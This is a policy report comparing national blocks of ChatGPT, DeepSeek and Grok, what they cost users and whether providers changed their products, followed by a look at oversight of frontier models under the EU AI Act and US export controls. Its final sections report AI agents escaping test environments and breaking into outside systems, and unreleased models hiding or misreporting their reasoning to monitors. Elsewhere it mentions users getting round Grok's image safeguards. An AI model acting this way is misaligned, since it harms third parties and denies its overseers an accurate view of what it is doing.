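| Study | Programmers | Period | Main result |
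|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and two after the suspension began | Chance of releasing software fell by about half among those who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear change in overall output; a small rise among less experienced users |
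| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four-week suspension and four weeks after | Output fell by 6.4% during the suspension, and by about 15% among the newest quarter of users |

The 50% figure is not a fair estimate of what Italian programmers lost. It covers only software releases by programmers who listed an organisation. On an average day, 2.4% of them released a new version of some software, and the suspension cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The drop had gone by the third working day, and their total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

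In the 2024 paper, less experienced programmers (those who had joined GitHub since 2017) were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT gave wrong answers that beginners struggled to spot and fix, though it may just have distracted them. More experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported bugs and requests.

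Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, and they argue that a few days are too short to judge software work. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because they found a similar fall in overall output when they looked at only the first week of the suspension. The two teams also compared Italy with different countries and used different definitions of inexperience and measures of output.

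Some of the results in *Beyond Code* are also puzzling. Programmers' reviews and discussions of one another's work did not fall significantly during the suspension, but rose 9.6% above their earlier level once ChatGPT returned. Four weeks after regaining access, the newest users were still producing less than they had before the suspension. The suspension may have disrupted their habits, or something else may have affected Italian programmers that spring. A large sample can't rule out the second explanation, because only one country lost access.

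The teams even disagree about which other chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Claude and Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bonabi and colleagues also found little sign of a mass switch to Copilot among programmers, since output fell by similar amounts in the programming languages that Copilot fully supported and in those it didn't.

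A modest loss over the whole month seems most likely, because *Beyond Code* covers the full month and VPN use would have made the measured loss look smaller. It is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost. Neither team could see who had used ChatGPT, and both studied only public GitHub projects.

### What did it cost analysts and investors?

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined 177 financial analysts who followed 112 Italian companies. About a third seemed to work in Italy, judging by their office phone numbers. Comparing them with foreign analysts who followed the same company largely removes the effect of news about that company. During the suspension, the analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely than the foreign analysts to issue a forecast. The version published in 2025 also reports that forecasts became less accurate.

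The 2023 paper also compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of 228 similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the suspension, shares of Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, did about 9% worse than the comparison predicted. Shares of smaller and younger companies also did worse than those of larger and older ones.

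The 9% figure is better understood as a measure of investors' fears about Italy than as the cost of losing ChatGPT for four weeks. Those companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, and the team suggests that investors may have stayed worried about future regulation. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant fall.

Jeremy Bertomeu concluded from the results that regulators should weigh costs and benefits and consult the public before imposing a ban (Savat, 2023, *A cautionary tale*, an article from his university). But the studies measure only the costs. They leave out the value of the notices and objection forms that OpenAI introduced for people across Europe, which would be hard to measure. Bertomeu's point about consultation is stronger. A public deadline might have produced the same changes without cutting anyone off, though the Garante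 would have had less leverage.

The Italian figures are also a poor guide to how much harm a block would do today. In April 2023 ChatGPT was four months old and had few rivals in Italy. People can now switch to another chatbot much more easily, which makes blocking one less disruptive. But many more businesses now rely on a particular company's models for their daily work, and a sudden block would harm them more.

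### The thin evidence on DeepSeek and Grok

South Korea has the best figures for DeepSeek, though they can't show what the download pause did. The research firm Wiseapp Retail counted about 1.2 million smartphone users of DeepSeek there in the fourth week of January 2025, according to PBS. The privacy regulator had no estimate of its own. Daily use and new installations had already dropped sharply by 9 February, according to Bloomingbit's *China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings*, and the pause didn't begin until the 15th. Workplace bans and alarming news coverage probably account for part of the earlier fall, and some people may have lost interest.

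DeepSeek also lost popularity in China, where nobody had blocked it. Its downloads there fell by 72% in the second quarter of 2025, and its users by 9%, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek chatbot loses ground in China* (2025).

Korean reports also credited the pause with sending people to ChatGPT. Its daily users in South Korea rose from 760,766 on 16 February to 855,979 two days later, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads... "Trust Only ChatGPT" Gains Reflective Benefits*. But 16 February was a Sunday, when people may use a work tool less, and DeepSeek had already left the app stores the evening before. ChatGPT had also been growing for weeks. Some people probably switched, but we can't tell from these numbers how many.

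No public figures seem to show how many people kept using DeepSeek in Italy after its app disappeared, or Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia after it was blocked. Scattered reports that Grok still worked in those two countries prove that the blocks were incomplete, but they don't show whether the blocks stopped 10% of use or 90%. Nobody seems to have measured demand for VPNs during those blocks either.

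### Does keeping people out protect anyone?

Whether a block is useful when some people get around it depends on whether the chatbot endangers its users or somebody else. DeepSeek's users risked their own data, so a block protects each person it keeps out, even if others evade it. People who use a VPN to reach DeepSeek have presumably heard the warnings and accepted the risk. Adults can reasonably ask why the government didn't just issue a warning, as Lithuania's did. A block is easier to justify on a government's own devices, where a careless employee can expose other people's data.

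With Grok, the victims were the people in the pictures. Blocking it in Indonesia could not stop someone in another country from altering an Indonesian woman's photo, and the users most determined to make such pictures had the most reason to get around the block with a VPN.

But much of the abuse was casual, and small obstacles can deter casual users. Having to find a VPN might put them off, much as X's decision to limit access to paying customers did. This makes a brief block on Grok defensible while its safeguards were failing, even though some people could get around it and it cut off lawful users. Blocking only the image tools would have reduced that disruption. xAI could do this, but internet companies can't easily separate those tools from the rest of an encrypted app or website.

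The four-week block on ChatGPT in Italy did least for people whose data OpenAI had already used for training. It did not remove that data or give anyone a way to object, so it could help those people only by making OpenAI change its practices.

### Can a leaky block still put pressure on a provider?

A provider can lose business even if its keenest users get around the block. People who have never tried a service rarely set up a VPN to reach it, and companies with strict rules avoid it. A public order may also worry customers and regulators in other countries. OpenAI met the Garante's first conditions within a month, even though many people were searching for VPNs.

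Indonesia openly used its block on Grok to press for compliance. On 26 January 2026, the communications minister told a parliamentary committee that Grok would stay blocked while the government awaited "certainty of compliance", according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). The block had gaps, but it was enough to get written promises from X Corp.

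Pressure works only if the provider wants to operate in the country and knows what it must do to return. DeepSeek denied operating in Italy, so the Garante had little to threaten it with. Turkey published no condition for lifting its order against Grok's account, so xAI could only guess which subjects to avoid.

This pressure also burdens lawful users, whose patience is limited. During the ChatGPT suspension, Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, publicly called for the return of the tool, which many young people and companies used. A government that wants to press a provider should therefore set clear conditions, check them quickly and lift the block once the provider meets them. If the provider plainly won't comply, the block should stay only if it protects people enough to justify keeping it. The Garante's order against DeepSeek does poorly on that test. Almost two years later,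 it no longer seems to put much pressure on the company, and it burdens Italian users little mainly because they can still use the website.

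## Do these measures change what developers do?

A block is meant to keep users out, but a regulator may care more about whether it leads the provider to build a safer product. Most of the main cases led the provider to change something, but usually the parts of the service that were easiest to change.

The easiest change for a provider is to its notices, the warnings and policies that people read. Account controls, such as age checks, take more work. A provider can also change how it handles data, or limit a feature such as photo editing. Changing the model itself is the most far-reaching change, because the same model may serve every product and country.

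| Case | What the provider changed | Level | Where | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's suspension in Italy | Training notice, objection forms, age checks | Notices, account controls | Partly across Europe; outside age checks in Italy only | Apparently; the ruling that annulled the fine did not undo them |
| DeepSeek and Italy's privacy order | Withdrew its app beforehand; later rewrote its privacy policy and appointed an EU representative | Availability, notices | App in Italy; policy across Europe | New policy still there in December 2025; app's status unclear |
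| DeepSeek in South Korea | Stopped passing on prompts; added a Korean policy, age checks and a training opt-out | Data handling, notices, account controls | South Korea, as far as is known | No public sign of a reversal |
| DeepSeek and Italy's consumer authority | Italian warnings and terms; a promise to reduce invented answers | Notices, and possibly the model | Warnings for Italian users; a better model could help everyone | Warnings in place in April 2026; no public test of the model |
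| Device bans and Berlin's notices against DeepSeek | Nothing known | None | None | Not applicable |
| Turkish orders against Grok | X deleted or hid some posts | Individual posts | Hidden posts in Turkey only | Courts have since ordered more posts blocked |
| Poland's letter about Grok | Nothing that the letter clearly caused | None | None | Not applicable |
| Grok's sexual images | Limits on pictures of real people | Feature | Grok's X account worldwide; app and website less clear | Partly |
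| Ofcom's discovery about X's age checks | Closed a gap | Account controls | Britain at least | Too recent to tell |

Only DeepSeek's promise to the Italian consumer authority explicitly concerned how a company trains its model, and it included no target. xAI may have retrained its image generator in January 2026, but outsiders can't easily tell a retrained model from the old one with a new filter.

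Cost probably explains much of this pattern. DeepSeek can show a banner only to people who write in Italian. Retraining its model to satisfy Italy would be a one-time expense, but it would change the product for the whole world. A company has little reason to do that for one country unless it wanted the improvement anyway.

### Did Grok's image limits work?

The most likely example of a real change in behaviour is X's announcement on 14 January 2026 that the Grok account would stop making pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The restriction applied worldwide, so it also protected people in countries whose governments had done nothing.

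But the restriction applied only to the Grok account on X. According to a Futurism timeline, three news outlets reported a day later that the separate Grok app and website still produced photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the new safeguards blocked some of the more obvious requests, but that people could get around them with inventive wording. In March, Musk said of xAI's image and video generator, "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine" (quoted by PC Gamer). An R-rated film can contain nudity, but its actors have agreed to appear in it, so the comparison doesn't address images of people who haven't consented.

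The most detailed later check is WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (June 2026). Its reporters opened hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised pictures or videos, some made without the consent of the person shown. The people depicted included several celebrities and the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Users had shared some of the links on X within the previous few days.

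The reporters' findings show that xAI was still hosting the pictures five months after the scandal. The pictures carried no creation dates, so some may have been older than the January limits. Users' creations also don't seem to become public by default, and the reporters did not draw a random sample, so the findings can't show how often Grok made such pictures or whether it made fewer than in January.

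The pictures became unavailable after WIRED contacted the companies. X had relied on much the same method in its replies to Malaysia, removing pictures after somebody reported them. Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit AI content for years, told the magazine that Grok and X had made some changes but still fell short of other mainstream tools. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

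The limits seem to have ended the worst of the public use of xAI's chatbot on X to undress people in images. They did much less to restrict what people could make on xAI's own app and website, where fewer outsiders could see the results.

A better test would use photos of consenting volunteers. Every month, researchers would send the same requests to Grok through its X account, app and website, from several countries. They could then publish how often it refused. Ofcom's audit of X in February and March may have done part of this, but it covered Grok only on X, and its results are not public.

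### Who else was putting pressure on xAI?

Even if the January limits had worked perfectly, it would be hard to credit the blocks in Southeast Asia. Many other people were pressing the company at the same time:

- **French prosecutors.** Two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, contacted them on 2 January, the day ministers also reported the images. The prosecutors added the pictures to their existing case against X. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to POLITICO.
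- **Other governments.** India sent X a notice. Privacy International lists India and Japan among the countries that opened investigations, demanded removals or blocked Grok. Italy's Garante warned in early January that the images might break privacy law and even criminal law.
- **American states.** California was already investigating xAI by the time X announced its wider limit.
- **People in the pictures.** Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January. xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. A class action followed in a California federal court in March.
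- **App stores.** Campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove both Grok and X. Losing either store would have hurt the company far more than losing Malaysia.
- **The press.** xAI answered a request for comment in early January with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to Fortune (2026). X limited image generation to paying users within days of that article.

X introduced its first limit before any block, and the stricter one four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The order of events therefore doesn't show whose action led X to make these changes.

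Grok's case also lacks a comparison country. Economists could study Italy's suspension of ChatGPT because programmers in France and Spain kept the service. But X changed Grok's account everywhere at once, so comparing countries that blocked Grok with countries that didn't can't show whether the blocks caused the change.

The Philippine block comes closest to a separate test because it targeted the standalone website, which X's limits had not covered. Just after the block ended, the New York Times found that the app and website still allowed sexual content. That isn't encouraging, though no public test covered Philippine users.

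Some of the pressure came long after the blocks had ended. Musk did not appear for questioning in Paris on 20 April. The investigating judges can issue a warrant if he also ignores a summons from them, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits against SpaceX and X Corp., alleging that Grok's designers ignored industry safety standards and deliberately chose weak safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), Le Fil IA's French summary of an American report, says the lawsuits cite internal safety instructions, which allegedly told the system to assume good faith and said that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily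 mean a minor.

The states also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, leaving the centre running it unable to act in 90% of cases. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, Grok's weak safeguards were partly a business decision, and a penalty would have to outweigh the gain the company expected. Vergnolle likewise writes that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value.

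xAI has tried to put the responsibility on users. In July it sued Terry Wayne Harwood, aged 67, in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). Suing users may deter some of them. It also lets the company present the scandal as misuse by individuals, when the two states blame the product's design.

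### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX, xAI's new owner, prepared to sell shares to the public in summer 2026. American law required it to describe its main risks, so its stock-market filing gives an unusual view of how it regards this pressure.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, names Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as sources of "heightened risks". These include "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", lawsuits and limits on selling the product in some countries. The company discloses investigations in the United States and abroad into sexual images, including images of children, along with several proposed class actions. It also warns that Apple or Google could remove its apps for breaking their rules.

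The filing mentions the "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". This presumably includes the blocks in Southeast Asia, though the passage names no country. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported the same words in an earlier version and noted that a company does not necessarily expect every outcome it lists. Companies tend to list risks broadly, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue later.

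The filing shows that, five months after the scandal, SpaceX was still offering the "Spicy" mode and telling investors that such features gave users "greater flexibility and control". The company evidently considered the legal risk worth disclosing but not serious enough to drop the mode.

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Only part of this was for complaints about Grok's images. Clubic mistakenly treats the whole sum, about €460 million, as the legal risk from Grok.

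By August the reserve for probable litigation losses had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes disputes over patents, privacy and content moderation as well as Grok's pictures, so the fall doesn't show that the legal risk from Grok had shrunk. The reserve also covers only losses that are "probable and reasonably estimable", so it may leave out a European fine that nobody can yet predict.

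Nobody outside the company knows how much it expects Grok's images to cost, but the entire $530 million was about an eighth of SpaceX's net loss in the first quarter of 2026.

### How much does a penalty deter? An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical provider earns €40 billion a year, 2% of it in one country. That is €800 million a year, or about €15.4 million a week, so a four-week block there would cost the provider about €62 million in lost sales. This is roughly four times the €15 million fine Italy imposed on OpenAI.

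A much larger fine can matter even if it is unlikely. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of turnover, which for the provider is €2.4 billion. A 10% chance of paying that has an expected cost of €240 million.

But the provider won't pay that fine soon, and may never have to. Suppose the decision takes three years, the provider could earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime, and courts annul one such fine in four.

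| What the provider takes into account | Expected cost of the fine today |
|---|---|
| A 10% chance of paying €2.4 billion | €240 million |
| A wait of three years | €180 million |
| A one-in-four chance of annulment | €135 million |

The block still costs €62 million, because the provider loses those sales at once and probably can't recover them even if a court later finds the block unlawful. That makes blocks effective pressure, but also a reason to use them carefully. If the chance of the fine were 5% instead of 10%, its expected cost would be about €68 million, barely more than the block.

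Whether either penalty changes the product depends on the cost of the repair. A banner costing €1 million is clearly worth adding. But if the regulator objects to a feature that earns €60 million a year, the income from the three years before the decision is worth about €149 million today. This is more than the expected fine of €135 million, so a provider interested only in money would keep the feature until the decision.

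A long block might change the provider's mind, because after about ten weeks, at €15 million a week, it would have cost more than the feature earns. But switching the feature off only in the blocking country would cost the provider far less: €1.2 million a year, if the feature's income is spread across countries like the rest of its sales. This is probably the main reason providers so often respond to one country's pressure with a fix that applies only there.

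A company loses less from a block if customers have paid in advance or use a VPN, and lost sales are not the same as lost profit. A free service may have few local sales to lose. But bad publicity can also hurt the company in other countries, and managers may fear prison or a search of their offices, which can't be measured in money.

A government can also put pressure on a developer by acting against a related business. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged breaches by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, as it complains in its filing. Grok, X and Starlink now belong to one group, so governments have more businesses to threaten. But Starlink's customers have nothing to do with Grok's pictures, so penalizing Starlink over them would be much harder to justify than a measure aimed at Grok.

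### Changes that are harder to see

A company may respond to regulators by launching a product late or not at all. Lists of enforcement cases rarely show this, because regulators don't have to issue an order. SpaceX says in its filing that laws and official scrutiny may limit or delay new products in some countries. It adds that such rules and investigations have already led to "unfavorable outcomes", in a list that includes product development delays, but it doesn't name a product that was held back.

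Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were both available elsewhere before they launched in the EU. European rules may have contributed to the delays, but a company can also delay a launch because it lacks staff, computing power or support for local languages, so the delays alone don't show which reason mattered most.

A delay can protect people if the company uses the time to fix something. Otherwise it only leaves Europeans without the product while people elsewhere use the same version. Regulators who want credit for preventing harm and critics who blame them for holding back useful tools both need to know why the company waited, but a company seldom publishes its reasons.

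Country-specific versions are easier to observe. DeepSeek's settlement with Italy led to the company's first such version, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*. When the newspaper checked the website soon after the settlement, the warning about false answers was longer in Italian than in English. DeepSeek's model can mislead people in either language, so English readers needed the longer warning too.

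Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the newspaper that changing the interface and terms was relatively easy, while technical improvements were "harder to guarantee". SpaceX says its safeguards include "market-specific restrictions on certain content categories" where local laws require them. Such restrictions let a company obey Indonesia's rules on sexual images without changing what Americans can make. They also make it easier to obey a law like Turkey's on insulting the president without censoring users in other countries.

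A provider can also change its legal position without changing its product. The Garante eventually lost its case over ChatGPT because of OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, which the Irish authority recognised in February 2024. Setting up in Ireland did not by itself make ChatGPT's answers more accurate.

Companies often act before anyone orders them to. DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Italian stores before the Garante's decision, and X closed the gap in its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised it. These quick responses suggest that the prospect of an order can work as well as an order, at least when the change is easy to make. But they also help companies avoid an official finding, which leaves other regulators and victims without a ruling to rely on.

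### Cosmetic repairs or growing pressure?

Critics of fragmented regulation can cite most of the entries in the comparison table. Each authority enforced its own law, and providers mostly responded with notices, forms and filters that satisfied that law. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the chatbot had become safer overall.

Even a good fix by a large company may not reach the sites where much of the harm occurs. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photos of women. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, shown in or associated with deepfake pornography. They conclude that EU rules act too late, depend on victims to complain and reserve the strongest duties for the largest platforms, while most of the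 harm is on small sites, often abroad.

The headline figure of one in six women members needs care because it counts more than live images. Manipulated sexual images were live for eight members, all women. The figure also includes people whose names appeared beside links to nudification tools, and people with search results that led to nothing or to sites the authorities had already seized. The results from seized sites do support the argument about leftovers, since Google still returned results from one such site for ten members almost four months after the seizure.

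Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to share responsibility, so that regulators can also reach the small sites. This seems more promising than a series of blocks, because a nudification business in the British Virgin Islands can ignore the Garante but still needs a payment processor.

The more hopeful view is that small pressures add up. In the invented example, four-week blocks in ten countries of the same size could cost the provider about €620 million, more than three times the €180 million the feature would earn in three years. Lawsuits, fines and warnings to shareholders would add to the pressure. A company might then decide that fixing the feature properly was simpler than fighting in every country.

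Pressure from several authorities works only if they want roughly the same change. The authorities that acted against DeepSeek wanted different things. South Korea wanted it to stop passing on prompts, Italy's consumer authority wanted warnings, and governments that banned it from their devices objected to its being Chinese. DeepSeek could meet the first two demands separately but could do nothing about the third.

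Almost every government wanted the same thing done about Grok's pictures, and a fix limited to one country could not have achieved it. If X had restricted Grok only in Indonesia, someone in another country could still have used it to undress an Indonesian woman in a picture and posted the result where Indonesians would see it. This probably helps explain why X changed the Grok account worldwide, and it makes Grok the best evidence that pressure from many countries can accumulate.

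Despite the pressure, SpaceX did not drop the "Spicy" mode or raise Grok's safeguards to its rivals' standard. The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits may have a better chance of forcing changes because they challenge the instructions behind Grok's refusals. Changing those instructions could affect what the app and website produce in private as well as what the account posts in public.

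## Could these tools oversee the most capable models?

Most of the measures against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok began with something outsiders could see, such as a post, a picture or a privacy policy. Frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, can do damage without leaving such visible evidence.

Blocking a chatbot's website would not have prevented three security incidents in 2026. An OpenAI agent, an AI that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its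 AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

### Four problems for a regulator

A government that wanted to oversee frontier models would have to deal with:

- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, before a company releases the model
- models that a company uses only internally
- harm that no user sees as an output, such as a break-in by an agent
- published weights, which nobody can recall

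The existing measures deal with these problems only in part.

| Measure | Capabilities before release | Internal use | Harm without a visible output | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection order | Can stop training on personal data, but doesn't test what the model can do | Applies if the work uses personal data | Covers leaks of personal data, if the authority hears of them | Can't recall copies |
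| Block or app-store removal | No | No | No | Can cut off websites that offer the model, but not private copies |
| Ban on government devices | No | No | Protects only the government's own systems | Can keep downloaded models out of those systems |
| DSA notice | No | No | No | Could report a download page, if the material is illegal |
| DSA duties for very large services | Risk assessment before launching some functions | Doubtful | Only if the harm comes from the service | No |
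| Consumer commitments | No | No | No | No |

A referral is a request for another authority to act, so its effect is limited by that authority's powers. A company can be fined for any of these problems, but only if it has broken a law that covers them.

Of these tools, data protection law applies earliest in a model's development. The Irish authority used it to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and the British authority is examining how xAI developed Grok. But a model can learn to find security flaws from code that contains no personal data, so a company could fully satisfy a privacy regulator and still build a dangerous model.

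The DSA's duty to assess some functions before launch looks more promising, but whether it applies depends on the size of the audience. The DSA's strictest rules would not apply to a model that a few hundred companies use to probe computer networks, even though it could be more dangerous than a chatbot with 100 million users.

The older measures have practical strengths. Data protection authorities can act within days and impose large fines, so providers have more reason to comply with their orders than with a voluntary safety pledge. Officials in Italy, South Korea and Southeast Asia have also learned how to get answers from a foreign provider and what to ask for before letting its service return.

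### The models that Washington halted

One government has halted a frontier model because of its capabilities. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was for a smaller group.

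Kahn (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

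Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. The demonstration it saw had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

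On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

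OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. At the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order letting officials vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). By July the administration was reportedly deciding who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

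The June order was far more powerful than any of the national blocks. Italy could block ChatGPT only within its own borders, but the US government made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide within hours because its developer was American. The order also applied inside Anthropic, barring its foreign staff, though its terms allowed American employees to carry on. But it came after the launch, and it would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the model's weights.

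Its weakness was the lack of a public standard. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, hardly any company could release a model, since nobody knows how to prevent jailbreaks completely. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government never published evidence to rebut it. The government also doesn't seem to have published a test showing that the models were safer when they came back.

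### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates models directly. It sets rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". This is the risk that the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add other models to this group.

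Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- test it, including by trying to defeat its safeguards
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack

The Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The developers of those models must do the testing before they publish the weights, the only time when testing can prevent copies from spreading.

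The powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, sets them out article by article.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Yes, since August |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None |
| Article 93 | Call on a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
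| Article 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | None |

Under Article 93, the Commission makes a formal request, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. This is less direct than headlines about "blocking" models suggest. The threat of a fine should work on a company with offices and customers in Europe, but it might work less well on one that denies being subject to EU law, as DeepSeek did in its dealings with the Garante.

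Amendments to the Act that took effect shortly before these powers began delayed the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. They also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office will help oversee AI systems that run on general-purpose models or form part of very large platforms and search engines, according to the EU announcement reproduced in 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. That presumably includes Grok on X.

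### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, writes that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers that received the requests.

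In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny reports that the office sent them after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them.

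Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the unit that would evaluate those models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They might have to examine models from several companies at once, and each company can replace its models within months.

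The office also relies on companies to report their own accidents. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The victim of a fake nude on X can complain, and a regulator can check the web address, but an escaped agent may leave traces only in the records of the company that built it and the company it attacked.

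### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Commission says that providers' duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less sure how far the office's powers extend to unreleased models. He told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", centred on concepts such as "placing on the market".

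The wording of the Act supports his doubt. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If a model later goes on sale, the Commission can reasonably argue that the provider should have managed the risks from the start of training, but that argument is much harder to make if the company never sells the model.

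A recall would also be an odd remedy for a model that nobody outside the company has. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has shut down one model and now uses another. He suggests that regulators could instead require precautions, such as keeping a model off the internet until the company has fixed a safety problem. Such precautions would address a break-in by an agent much more directly than removing a product from the European market.

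### Models that the public never sees

The gap matters because the most capable models may stay inside the companies that make them. Madison Mills's November 2026 report for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

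The sources are anonymous, but part of the story is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the attack on Hugging Face.

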